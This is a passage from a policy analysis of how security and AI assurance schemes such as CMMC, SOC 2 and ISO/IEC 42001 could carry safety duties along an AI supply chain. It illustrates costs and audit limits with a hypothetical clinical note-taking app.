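The task force first met on 16 July and had 60 days to review the scheme. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reports that its members came from across the Pentagon, the SBA and the White House, and that Davies promised to publish the task force's report. The task force's call for evidence drew more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Firms that faced the cost had the most reason to respond, so the responses are weak evidence of what suppliers as a whole think.

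Davies criticised the scheme in September for relying too much on assessments at a single point in time, which would be a bigger weakness for frequently updated AI products. She also wanted more attention to the machines and control systems that keep a factory running, which CMMC mostly leaves to spot checks.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the task force had since outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the scheme's long-standing problems. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has brought back mandatory outside assessments, so the suspension appears to remain in force as of early December 2026. Larger reforms may take years. In *The DoD said this was out of scope* (2026), a discussion by Summit 7, which sells compliance services, the speakers doubted that the Pentagon could finish changing the regulation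 before the 2028 election.

Other parts of the American government are moving towards self-assessment too. A rule proposed in June would extend the duty to protect controlled information to nearly all federal contractors. It would rely on their own statements and normal contract management rather than outside assessors.

### A budget for the eight-person firm

CMMC is a demanding scheme for defence suppliers, and the app firm in the hospital example would more likely need Cyber Essentials, a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The budget below compares the app firm's first-year costs with those of a 500-person software company. All the prices and staff times are assumptions. Turnover is set at £125,000 per employee, which is £1 million for the app firm and £62.5 million for the larger company, and staff time at £400 a day.

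| Scheme | Staff in firm | Fees | Staff time | Total | Per employee | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | 8 | £400 | 3 days, £1,200 | £1,600 | £200 | 0.16% |
| Cyber Essentials | 500 | £600 | 20 days, £8,000 | £8,600 | £17 | 0.01% |
| SOC 2 | 8 | £20,000 | 40 days, £16,000 | £36,000 | £4,500 | 3.6% |
| SOC 2 | 500 | £60,000 | 250 days, £100,000 | £160,000 | £320 | 0.26% |
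| ISO/IEC 42001 | 8 | £10,000 | 50 days, £20,000 | £30,000 | £3,750 | 3.0% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 500 | £40,000 | 250 days, £100,000 | £140,000 | £280 | 0.22% |
| All three | 8 | £30,400 | 93 days, £37,200 | £67,600 | £8,450 | 6.8% |
| All three | 500 | £100,600 | 520 days, £208,000 | £308,600 | £617 | 0.49% |

The small firm pays less in total but almost 14 times as much per employee. If its profit margin is 10%, the three schemes together would cost about two-thirds of its annual profit, compared with about 5% for the large company. They would also take 93 working days, or more than 40% of one person's year, and that person probably also writes the firm's software.

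The reason is that most of the cost hardly depends on size. A firm has to write a policy on who can change the system prompt whether it has eight employees or 500. If *F* is the fixed cost and *v* is the extra cost per employee, a firm with *n* employees pays:

cost per employee = *F*/*n* + *v*

With the SOC 2 figures in the table, *F* is about £34,000 and *v* is about £250, so fixed costs make up about 94% of the small firm's bill. Even if the small firm's costs were half as high as assumed and the large company's stayed the same, the small firm would still pay nearly seven times as much per employee as the large company.

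The budget probably overstates the cost of getting all three, since a firm could reuse some documents and evidence. Later years should also be cheaper, once the firm has written its procedures. But the table leaves out the cost of any changes the firm must make to pass, which can be more than the cost of the audit, as in CMMC.

As a rough check, the Pentagon's estimate of $102,000 for a Level 2 assessment comes to $34,000 a year over three years, or 3.4% of revenue for a firm that takes in $1 million a year. The SBA's estimate of $593,800 would be 59% of one year's revenue for the same firm. These estimates are for small firms in general, though, and many small defence suppliers have far more than eight employees.

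If one hospital's request is worth £7,500 a year on average, as in the earlier example, a single request would easily justify Cyber Essentials. The firm would need four requests to justify ISO/IEC 42001 and five to justify SOC 2 in the first year. A firm that sells to only one hospital would do better to turn down a contract that required either of these, and the hospital might then buy from a larger supplier whose product is no safer.

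### A cheaper first level

An AI scheme could start with a level that costs about as much as Cyber Essentials. CMMC already had a similar entry level, Level 1, which had 15 requirements and no outside assessor. The Pentagon estimated that assessments would cost from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type.

The problem with the Pentagon's scheme was that its cheap level did not protect small firms when their customers asked for a more expensive one. CSIS suggests discouraging contractors from imposing Level 2 on firms that need only Level 1. An AI scheme could go further and require a buyer to explain in writing which use of the product calls for the higher level. The hospital could then ask for the higher level if it switched on dose suggestions, but not just because it might do so later. A scheme owner might struggle to enforce this rule against private buyers, who can always choose another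 supplier without saying why.

A low price also limits what an assessor can check. £400 might pay for somebody to read the app firm's answers and a few documents, but not for a specialist to test whether the model still flags uncertain doses. The first level would suit a firm whose product can do little harm, but it would not address the hospital's main worry about a riskier product.

### One certificate for many customers

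A firm pays for a certificate once and can show it to every customer. The app firm's £36,000 SOC 2 report costs £7,200 per customer if five hospitals accept it, and £1,800 if 20 do. The firm saves more when the report replaces other work. If each hospital's own questionnaire takes the firm five days, or £2,000, the time saved would cover the report's cost once 18 hospitals accepted the report instead.

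Buyers often accept a certificate but still ask most of their own questions, as they do with Cyber Essentials. Lockheed Martin's policy is a better model because it specifies exactly which form a certified supplier can skip. Differences between schemes can also create extra work. CMMC uses the second revision of a federal security standard, while the proposed rule for civilian contractors uses the third, so a firm with both kinds of customer may have to satisfy both at once.

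The assessment industry supports this remedy. In its *CMMC RFI Response* (2026), the audit firm Schellman, which assesses clients against more than 90 frameworks, asked the task force to keep the programme and cut the duplicate proof. The Cyber AB also wanted less duplicate documentation and more consistent interpretation of the rules by assessors. Both would lose business if the Pentagon abandoned outside assessment, but these changes would also benefit the small firms that oppose it.

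### Controls inherited from a host

A small firm can avoid some work by using a host whose controls have already been assessed. If an app firm keeps its data on a certified cloud service, the assessor can rely on the host's certificate for data-centre locks and server backups, and check only what the firm does itself.

This could save assessors' time as well. Suppose 100 firms use the same host and half of each assessment concerns controls that the host runs. One assessment of the shared half would replace 100, and the total work would fall by almost 50%. Speakers from Summit 7 say an earlier version of the CMMC rule would have certified the IT companies that run small contractors' systems and let their clients inherit the result. They argue that dropping this provision pushed redundant work onto every client. Summit 7 has a stake in that argument, but the calculation above supports it whenever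 many firms use the same provider.

Inheritance helps less with dangers specific to AI. The host can protect the model's weights from theft and keep a record of requests, but it doesn't know whether the app firm has told the model to leave out caveats, or whether the fine-tuner has weakened the model's refusals. In the SOC 2 budget, if the host's controls saved half of the small firm's staff time, the bill would drop from £36,000 to £28,000. Most of that would be fees, and somebody would still have to examine the app. A mistake at the host would also affect all 100 firms, so the host would need a more thorough assessment than any of them.

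### Making the buyer pay

Defence suppliers can recover some of their costs from the Pentagon. In Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025), the Pentagon's Stacy Bostjanick expected contractors to pass the costs of compliance on to the government and warned that its programmes would become more expensive. CSIS explains that established suppliers can recover these costs more easily. A firm whose contract repays its costs may be able to charge for security work, while a firm on a fixed price has to build the expense into its next bid. A newcomer must find the money before it has won a contract, then compete with firms that already have compliant systems.

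Grants or loans would help small firms pay for certification. CSIS proposes ten-year loans, with forgiveness for firms that meet performance targets, and notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can cover CMMC costs. A bill in the US Senate would provide grants of up to $100,000 each for Level 2 assessments. A full grant would cover almost all of the Pentagon's estimated cost of an assessment, but only about a sixth of the SBA's estimate of the total cost. The programme's $50 million limit would pay for only 500 full grants, enough for fewer than one in 200 of the 120,000 firms the SBA counts.

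The Pentagon also offers free support through Project Spectrum, which provides training, tools and advisers who can help prepare the documents for an assessment. More than 21,000 companies had joined by July 2025, far more than the grants would reach. This support reduces the staff time that made up over half of the app firm's budget.

A hospital could similarly pay for the app firm's first certificate or pay more for the app. That would be fair, since the hospital wants the assurance, but every other hospital could then use the certificate for free. A group of hospitals that buy together could share the cost. A cloud host that sells to thousands of small AI firms could also contribute, and would have a commercial reason to if certified customers stayed longer or grew faster.

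## What does a SOC 2 report pass on to customers and from suppliers?

A small firm can rely on its host's controls only if somebody has written down which controls the host operates and which it leaves to its customers. SOC 2 reports document this in a standard way. A firm describes its own controls, lists what its customers must do for those controls to work, and states what it assumes its suppliers do. In principle, those lists could carry safety duties up and down an AI supply chain.

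The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) owns the SOC (System and Organization Controls) format. The API version of the hospital example has no fine-tuner. The eight-person app firm sends each dictation to the developer's hosted model, which returns a draft note. The app firm commissions a SOC 2 report to show to hospitals.

### Who writes the report

The app firm's managers would write much of the report. They describe the system and its controls, and sign a statement that the description is accurate. A licensed accountant then gives an opinion. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki says this opinion gives the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts.

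The accountant judges the controls against the criteria in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). A firm can choose any combination of the five categories, but the other four also use the security criteria.

| Category | What it concerns | A question it could cover in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protection against unauthorised access and damage | Who can change the system prompt? |
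| Availability | Whether customers can reach the system | Does the app work during a night shift? |
| Processing integrity | Complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised processing | Does the draft contain the dose the doctor dictated? |
| Confidentiality | Protection of information the firm has agreed to restrict | Does the firm delete the hospital's data when the contract ends? |
| Privacy | Collection, use, disclosure and disposal of personal information | Does the firm use patients' records for anything else? |

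Processing integrity is the category closest to the hospital's worry about wrong doses, but OpenAI's latest report covers only the other four, according to its *Trust Portal*. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists both the API and a version of ChatGPT for healthcare as within the scope of its SOC 2 work. Leaving out processing integrity is understandable, because a developer can't easily define "accurate" for uses it doesn't know about. But a hospital that received this report would learn how OpenAI protects its data and very little about whether the notes are right.

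### Why the firm sets its own bar

Many of the criteria require a firm to do something "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 report, these are mainly the commitments the firm has made to its customers in contracts or public statements. The criteria set outcomes that a firm must achieve, such as limiting physical access to its data centres, and the firm chooses the controls. The AICPA also publishes suggestions for meeting each criterion, called "points of focus", but an accountant doesn't have to assess whether a firm has addressed every one.

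METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) is a rare public example. METR is a non-profit with about 30 staff that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It commits to applying critical security patches and removing departing employees' access within three days. Another firm could commit to two weeks for each and might still get a favourable opinion, if the accountant thought two weeks was enough for the firm to keep its promises to customers.

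METR also chose the scope of its report, which covers the platform where it runs evaluations, for security only, and excludes the separate environments its developers use for experiments. The app firm could similarly include its note-taking service but leave out a test version into which staff sometimes paste real dictations.

Pawlicki defends this flexibility by arguing that firms differ, so a badge implying they had all done the same things would mislead. A payroll company and a note-taking app do need different controls. But the flexibility also means that a hospital comparing two app firms cannot assume that two favourable opinions mean equal safety.

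### Type 1 and Type 2

A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the firm's controls were suitably designed as of one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, and includes the accountant's tests and results. If the app firm requires a second person to approve every change to the system prompt, an accountant preparing a Type 1 report would check that the rule makes sense. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might also take 25 changes from the past six months and check whether each was approved.

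A SOC 2 report can cover a short period. Iterative's *A Type 2 Independent Service Auditor’s Report on Controls Relevant To Security* (2024) covers three months. OpenAI's latest report covers the 12 months to June 2026, but it can't show how the company's controls have operated since then.

METR's Type 1 report describes its controls as of 1 August 2025, but the accountant signed it on 16 December. METR disclosed in the report that between those dates it had changed the main internal service it used and developed, so the report was partly out of date before anyone outside METR could read it.

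### What customers must do

Some of a firm's controls work only if its customers do their part. The app firm can require a password, but it can't know that a doctor has left the hospital unless the hospital closes the account. Accountants call the customer's part a "complementary user entity control", which Linford & Co, an audit firm, describes as the customer's responsibility.

The same device could carry safety duties. A duty belongs on the list if the firm needs it to keep a commitment, so the app firm would first have to promise something about the notes and include processing integrity in its report. It could then list controls like these:

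| Control | Who operates it | Commitment that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor reads each draft before it enters the record | Hospital | Notes in the record match the dictation |
| The app can save drafts but not write to the record | Integrator | No draft enters the record without approval |
| Staff use the app only for ward notes | Hospital | The firm has tested the app for the way doctors use it |
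| The hospital reports any wrong dose within one working day | Hospital | The firm corrects dangerous faults quickly |
| The hospital closes the accounts of staff who leave | Hospital | Only authorised people can read dictations |

The last row is typical of a security report. The other rows cover how people use an AI product, but they fit the format equally well. The developer could write its own list for the app firm, telling it to keep the instruction to flag uncertain doses and to retest the app before switching to a new model version. Anthropic's usage policy already requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations on doses. A developer could also list that review as a user control, so that its customers' accountants would see it.

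This arrangement is weak because the accountant who examines the app firm does not visit the hospital. In Iterative's report, the accountant's conclusion that Iterative met its commitments depends on its customers' and suppliers' complementary controls also having operated effectively. If the hospital's doctors stop reading the drafts, the app firm's report remains accurate, but the hospital no longer has the assurance it thinks it has.

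To see how much this condition can matter, suppose the app firm's controls work 95% of the time, the developer's 90% and the hospital's 60%, and that failures are independent. All three then work together about 51% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6). The accountant's opinion covers only the app firm's controls. Making those perfect would raise the total only to 54%, while getting the hospital's to 90% would raise it to 77%. These figures are invented, but the hospital's is lowest because doctors in a hurry are more likely to skip a review than a server is to fail to encrypt data.

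If the app firm has its own SOC 2 report, the developer could pass a duty to it with some independent checking. Scytale's *Carved Out vs Inclusive Method*, a guide from a compliance software vendor, advises firms to obtain a supplier's report regularly and review the user controls in it. The app firm's accountant could then check that the firm had read the developer's list of controls and acted on it. The duty would probably not pass on to a hospital that uses the app, because a hospital is unlikely to commission a SOC 2 report on how its doctors use software.

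User controls also shift blame to the customer. If a patient received a wrong dose, the app firm could point to the control requiring the hospital to review every draft. The firm therefore has a reason to write a long list, including duties that no busy ward could perform. The hospital can object before it signs, but only if someone there reads the list. METR's report has no user controls, since METR could meet its commitments without them. That is plausible for a platform that only METR's staff operate.

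### What the firm assumes about its suppliers

If a firm needs a supplier's controls to meet its own commitments, the supplier is a "subservice organisation". The controls that the firm assumes the supplier operates are "complementary subservice organisation controls". METR, for example, runs its platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and assumes that AWS guards its data centres and destroys old equipment properly.

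METR's software list also includes OpenAI, as an "AI tool", and Hugging Face, for access to models and data. The report does not treat either as a subservice organisation, so it contains no assumptions about their controls. This may be reasonable, because METR's commitments concern the security of its platform, not the behaviour of the models it tests.

The app firm would have less excuse to leave out its developer, which receives patients' dictations and writes the drafts. For a security report, the firm could assume that the developer limits which employees can see the data. If the report also covered the accuracy of the notes, the firm could assume that the developer tests whether each new model version still flags uncertain doses, and that the developer warns customers before replacing the old version.

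But writing down an assumption does not oblige the supplier to do anything. The developer may never see the app firm's report, let alone agree to it. The app firm would need to check each assumption against its contract with the developer or the developer's SOC 2 report. A report like OpenAI's could well support the assumption about employees' access to data, but it is unlikely to include tests of dose warnings.

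The app firm could fill such a gap itself. Before switching to a new model version, it could run 200 test dictations with doubtful doses and delay the switch if too many went unflagged. This would turn an assumption about the developer into a control that the app firm's accountant can examine. The accountant could confirm that the firm ran the test each time and acted on the result, though not necessarily that 200 dictations were enough.

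### Leaving a supplier out of the audit

A firm's SOC 2 report can treat a subservice organisation in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the accountant examines the supplier's relevant controls along with the firm's own. Under the carve-out method, the accountant does not examine the supplier. The firm describes what the supplier does and which controls it expects the supplier to have, as Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains. METR carved out AWS, and its accountant states that the examination did not include AWS's services.

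Carving out is "by far the more common approach", according to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*, because it doesn't require the supplier's cooperation. The alternative would be unrealistic for the app firm, since a leading AI developer would have to open its operations to an accountant hired by an eight-person customer, and then do the same for thousands of others. Commissioning one report and giving it to everybody is far cheaper for the developer.

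When a report carves out a supplier, the customer has to put the reports together itself. To follow a dictation from the ward to the model and back, the hospital would need reports from the app firm, the developer and perhaps a cloud host. It would have to check that the periods overlap, that the developer's scope includes the product the app uses, and that every control one firm assumes another has in place appears in the other firm's report. Large banks may have staff for this, but most hospitals would probably do it only for their most important systems, if at all.

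The AICPA has a stricter rule for examinations of a company's whole cybersecurity programme. Management remains responsible for all controls, including those a third party performs, and must describe them. An AICPA comparison in a 2022 submission to the US Department of Labor contrasts this with SOC 2, which lets management choose whether to carve out a supplier's controls. An AI scheme could apply the stricter rule to a few critical controls, so that the app firm could not carve out responsibility for testing the model.

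In the open-weight branch, a fine-tuner that hands over a file may not be providing a service, which is what SOC 2 examines. In March 2020, the AICPA introduced SOC for Supply Chain, an examination for firms that make or distribute products. There, processing integrity concerns whether the firm's processes yield goods that meet their specifications. A fine-tuner could in principle commission this examination for its model, but it would write the specifications itself.

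### How reports travel

A SOC 2 report is normally confidential, which limits who can read the duties it lists. METR's accountant restricts use of METR's report to METR, its existing and prospective users and business partners, their advisers, and regulators, provided they know enough to understand it. METR has nevertheless put the report on its website. A firm can instead publish a SOC 3 report, which contains the accountant's opinion but leaves out the detailed tests and results.

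Some suppliers let their customers share the suppliers' SOC 2 reports. Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2* (2024) lets certain customers give the report to users of their own services. These customers must explain in writing what Microsoft does for those services, record who receives the report, provide that record on request, and pass the terms on to those users. Salesforce offers OpenAI's *SOC 2 Report* through its own compliance site to people who accept OpenAI's confidentiality terms.

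The hospital could therefore read the developer's report without a contract with the developer. This moves the accountability horizon one firm further up the supply chain at almost no extra cost, but only if the app firm reveals which developer it uses. The developer's user controls are still addressed to the app firm, but the hospital could ask whether the app firm had carried them out.

### Uptake without a law

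SOC 2 has spread mainly because customers ask for it. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reports that many firms want a report to fulfil a contract with a business partner. Pawlicki calls it a "market imperative" for service providers. She speaks for the body that owns the format, but AI companies' behaviour supports her claim. OpenAI has a Type 2 report, and Anthropic lists Type 1 and Type 2 reports for its commercial products, even though few of their customers could force them to get one.

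The total number of SOC 2 reports is hard to establish because private accounting firms issue them to restricted readers. KPMG's *Control assurance* gives the firm's output as more than 2,000 controls reports worldwide, but this includes reports on financial controls and other formats. Dozens of software vendors now help firms prepare for SOC 2, and some advertise links to accountants who produce thousands of reports a year. These marketing claims suggest a large market but don't show what share of suppliers has a report, so there is no equivalent of the British figures for Cyber Essentials.

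SOC 2 also gives firms a reason to ask their own suppliers for reports, which Cyber Essentials mostly does not. METR, for example, reviews AWS's SOC 2 report every year and cites this as one of its controls. In the coverage model, yearly reviews like this should raise *p*, the chance that a firm passes a requirement on, at least when the requirement goes to suppliers, though nobody appears to have measured by how much. The increase would apply to the requirements the reports cover, which today are mostly about data security.

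### Whether customers read the reports

There is little direct evidence on this. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026), an opinion article prompted by unproven allegations that the start-up Delve fabricated reports, describes buyers who demand a report, receive it and move on. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers, so he benefits if buyers distrust the reports. His description is still believable, because a procurement officer can tick a box once the report arrives and gets no credit for studying its list of user controls.

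The accountants also seem to think customers have trouble using the reports. An AICPA working group is writing educational material for report users and reviewing whether the format meets their needs.

Some professional readers are more careful. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* (2025) reports that companies' financial auditors increasingly decline to rely on poor SOC 1 reports, which cover controls over financial reporting. KPMG competes with the cheaper firms it criticises, but these auditors do have a reason to be careful, because they must sign an opinion of their own that depends on the report. No one at the hospital has to sign such an opinion. A scheme could create a similar incentive by requiring a named person there to sign a statement that the hospital performs each user control, much as a board member signs a Cyber Essentials questionnaire.

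### AI criteria

As of December 2026, SOC 2 has no AI criteria in force. The AICPA last updated the Trust Services Criteria document in 2022, when it added and revised points of focus but left the criteria themselves unchanged (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has proposed changes to the criteria and will take comments until mid-January. KPMG expected the revision to streamline the criteria and cover emerging technologies such as AI. It is too early to know whether the final version will require anything specific of AI firms.

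The accounting profession wants to do AI assurance work. A July 2025 paper from the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart urged accountants to help develop criteria for it, according to a summary by NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* describes evaluating AI systems as a promising service for accountants, but notes that developers rarely grant the access needed.

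In the meantime, auditors fit AI into the existing criteria. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* starts from the general internal control framework behind the criteria and adds AI risks to parts such as governance and risk assessment. The criteria already call for firms to consider risks from new technologies and suppliers, and to control changes to their systems. An accountant could reasonably treat a new system prompt or model version as a change that needs testing and approval.

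This approach covers the process around the model much better than the model's answers. State of AI, an unsigned reference site, quotes April 2026 guidance in which Linford & Co says auditors can give assurance on the controls around an AI system, but not on its output. An accountant could therefore confirm that the app firm checks a sample of notes for invented doses each month, but the hospital would not know how often the app invents them unless the firm disclosed its results.

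Some firms may fill the gap by adding an outside standard. The related articles listed beside *A&A Focus recap* (Arman, 2025) include a November 2026 piece on combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Combining them could add AI-specific requirements to a report that buyers already ask for, but this would remain optional, and the app firm's customers would have to know to ask for it.

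For an accountant to give an opinion using new criteria, the AICPA would also require those criteria to be relevant, objective and complete, and to allow reasonably consistent measurement. "The app is safe" can't be measured consistently, but "The app flags at least 95% of uncertain doses in an agreed set of 500 dictations" could be, provided that doctors agreed on which doses were uncertain and the app firm had not tuned its product to those 500.

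Someone other than the firm should set the number in that criterion. Suppose two app firms each flag 94% of uncertain doses, but one has promised its customers 90% and the other 99%. If accountants judged each firm against its own promise, the firm with the lower promise would get the better result, and the other would learn to promise less. The AICPA, a health regulator or a large group of hospitals could prevent this by setting one minimum for every app that handles doses. Firms could still choose their own controls for meeting it.

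## What does ISO/IEC 42001 certify, and does it reach suppliers and customers?

SOC 2 has no AI criteria in force, but in December 2023 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable standard for managing AI. It might carry safety requirements along an AI supply chain, since it covers a firm's dealings with its suppliers and customers. However, it mostly requires firms to have a process for those dealings, and each firm decides how much risk is acceptable.

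### What the firm has to do

The official text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products. It counts a sole trader as an organisation, so one of the individuals who publish modified models on Hugging Face could in principle get certified. The firm first decides which of its activities to include. It then sets up a management system, which might look like this at the eight-person app firm:

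| Part of the system | What the standard requires | What the app firm might produce |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | Managers commit to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement | A page on how the firm uses AI with patients' dictations |
| Risk assessment | The firm estimates the consequences and likelihood of each risk and compares them with its own criteria | An entry that rates wrong doses as a high risk |
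| Risk treatment | The firm chooses controls, and a manager accepts the remaining risk | A rule that somebody tests each new system prompt |
| Impact assessment | The firm considers how intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and society | A note on what happens if doctors stop reading the drafts |
| Statement of applicability | The firm lists its controls and justifies what it included and left out | A table of controls with a reason beside each |
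| Internal audit | The firm checks its own system or pays someone to do so | A yearly check that the prompt tests took place |

Annex A of the standard lists reference controls. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, counts 38 of them in nine areas. The areas include data, the life cycle of AI systems and relationships with third parties. A firm must compare its own controls with this list to make sure it has not missed a necessary one, but it can leave out any control if it justifies the decision, and it can add its own.

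The firm sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, much as a firm with a SOC 2 report chooses its own commitments. One app firm could tolerate ten times as many missed dose warnings as another, and both could get certified. The standard has no levels of strictness and leaves each firm to match its controls to its risks, so the same text can apply to both an airport and a model developer.

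### Suppliers, customers and shared responsibilities

Three of the controls in Annex A concern other firms in the supply chain. AvISO, a British consultancy, reproduces their wording and the accompanying guidance.

The control on suppliers, A.10.3, requires the firm to have a process for ensuring that its use of suppliers' products and services fits its approach to responsible AI. The guidance advises the firm to consider how much risk each supplier poses when it selects suppliers, sets requirements for them and decides how closely to monitor them. If a supplier's model does not perform as intended, the firm should require the supplier to correct it. The firm should also make sure it gets adequate documentation.

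The control on shared responsibilities, A.10.2, requires the firm to allocate responsibilities among itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties. Its guidance goes further than most supplier contracts by advising the firm to document everyone involved in the AI system's life cycle and their roles. If the app firm followed this advice, it would have to find out which developer's model its fine-tuner had started from, which would extend the accountability horizon, at least in theory.

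The control on customers, A.10.4, is weaker. It requires the firm to consider customers' expectations and needs in its approach to responsible AI. According to the guidance, a firm can deal with some risks by giving customers the information they need to manage those risks themselves. For example, it should tell them the limits of the system's valid uses. The app firm would tell the hospital that it had tested the app only on ward notes, but the control would not require it to stop the hospital from using the app for discharge letters.

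None of the three controls requires a certified firm to buy from certified suppliers or to have its customers certified. In the coverage model, certifying one firm therefore does not automatically raise *p*, the chance that the next firm receives the same requirement. It may raise *p* indirectly, because asking suppliers for a certificate is an easy way for a firm to show an auditor that it checks them. But the app firm could also satisfy its auditor with a questionnaire or its own tests.

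Small firms often lack the bargaining power to make a developer correct its model. They can still follow the guidance by testing the model themselves and choosing another if it fails, which may be the most useful thing they can do.

A buyer that wants its suppliers to hold certificates has to ask for them separately. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires the company's AI suppliers to provide either an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or an independent assessment against the AI section of Microsoft's own rules. This applies to firms that develop AI systems and firms that install or run them for Microsoft. Microsoft's purchasing software checks a supplier's compliance status before new work can start. According to Schellman, an earlier version of the programme made the certificate compulsory for sensitive uses, such as those with legal or psychological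 effects on individuals.

Microsoft also requires suppliers to disclose any subcontractors that handle its personal or confidential data. This lets Microsoft identify companies one step further along the supply chain, but disclosure alone does not require those subcontractors to be certified.

### How the audit works

A firm applies to a certification body and states the scope it wants, the relevant processes it outsources, and whether a consultant helped build its management system. The certification body then audits the firm in two stages. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from an Indian accreditation board, reproduces many of the rules.

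Stage 1 establishes whether the firm is ready. Auditors from NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, review the firm's documents, its scope, its managers' commitment and the design of its controls, then discuss any gaps. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* describes a visit before stage 2 that usually lasts two days and includes a review of the firm's strategy with its top managers.

In stage 2, the auditors check whether the firm runs the management system it has described and whether that system works. At the app firm, they might choose a recent change to the system prompt, ask who approved it and look for the test results. The certification body then decides whether to issue a certificate, which is valid for three years.

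Auditors return for a surveillance audit at least once a year, and the firm needs a recertification audit before its three-year certificate expires. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the initial audit and often covers only a sample of the controls. Between visits, the firm must promptly report changes that may affect its management system, such as new owners, new key managers or major changes to processes. The rules do not mention new model versions, which a firm could release without changing any of its processes.

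The auditors must also determine whether the firm has achieved the objectives of its AI management system. This is the main way a product's performance can enter the audit. The auditors need evidence that the app firm flags 95% of uncertain doses if that is its objective, but evidence about complaints if its objective is instead to answer them within five days.

A firm can ask to withhold confidential material, including source code, raw data and records of how well its controls work. The certification body must then decide whether it can audit the firm adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit cannot go ahead until the firm grants suitable access.

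### Who audits, and for how long

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), sets the rules for certification bodies. It requires each auditor to have at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI, 24 hours of relevant training, and some experience of auditing management systems. Until the end of 2027, a team leader can count three audits against the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 in place of three AI audits.

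An auditor with a year of AI experience could probably tell whether a firm tests its model, but might struggle to judge whether the test is any good. ISO/IEC 42006 partly deals with this by requiring the audit team as a whole to understand machine learning, and each member to know the risks of the client's sector. It also protects the auditors' independence by barring a certification body from selling the firm advice on AI management, security or risk, carrying out its internal audits, or outsourcing the certification work.

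Audit time depends first on how many people work on AI. Sensiba, an audit firm, gives these figures, which it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006:

| People working on AI | AI producer | AI developer or provider | AI user | Firm with several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 46–65 | 10 days | 7 days | 7 days | 13 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

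A "producer" here is responsible for designing, developing, testing and deploying a product. NSAI adjusts its starting figure to account for regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive uses and reliance on third parties.

If all eight people at the app firm work on AI and the firm counts as a provider, its audit would take 3.5 days, or 0.44 days per person. A provider with 150 people working on AI would need nine days, or 0.06 days per person, so the small firm needs about seven times as much audit time per person. ISMS.online puts the initial audit fee at £5,000 to £25,000 or more, and each yearly visit at another 30% to 50% of that. With an initial fee of £10,000, the total over three years would be £16,000 to £20,000, excluding renewal.

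Even so, the audit leaves little time for examining models. If the fine-tuner has eight people working on AI and counts as a producer, its initial audit would take five days, and two surveillance visits at a third of that length would bring the total to about 8.3 days. If it releases a new version of its model every month, the auditors would have less than two hours for each of the 36 versions released over three years, even if they spent all their time examining models.

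### What the certificate covers

The scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can be narrow. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025) gives an example that covers only the use of a hosted platform by certain sales and marketing managers to check and report sales and marketing data. If the app firm had a certificate like this, the hospital would learn nothing about the clinical product from it.

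Certification bodies must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. They must also check that the firm's risk assessment covers services it shares or outsources. These rules should stop the app firm from certifying its clinical app while ignoring the model behind it, but they do not stop it from choosing a different AI system to certify. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* adds that a single department can get certified, and that a new business may be able to get certified before it is fully operating. The hospital would therefore need to check which product and role the certificate covers, and whether the product has been in use long enough to have a record.

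### Two certified firms and one unsafe app

Suppose the fine-tuner and the app firm both hold valid certificates that cover their clinical products. The fine-tuner accepts any model that flags at least 90% of uncertain doses, and its latest model flags exactly 90%. The app firm reads this result, approves the model and adds a system prompt that asks for tidy notes. This prompt causes the model to drop one in five flags. The app firm doesn't notice, because it tests only for missing sentences and formatting errors.

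The hospital's doctors would then see flags on 72% of uncertain doses (0.9 × 0.8), and the other 28% would look like ordinary doses. This could happen even if both firms had assessed their risks, assigned responsibilities, kept records and checked their suppliers.

The certification body has to ensure that each firm has identified the controls it needs, so a careful auditor might notice that a clinical app had no dose test, which would be a serious gap. But the app firm could then add a test and set its own pass mark at 70%, and the same app would pass.

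| What the hospital wants to know | What the fine-tuner has proved | What the app firm has proved |
|---|---|---|
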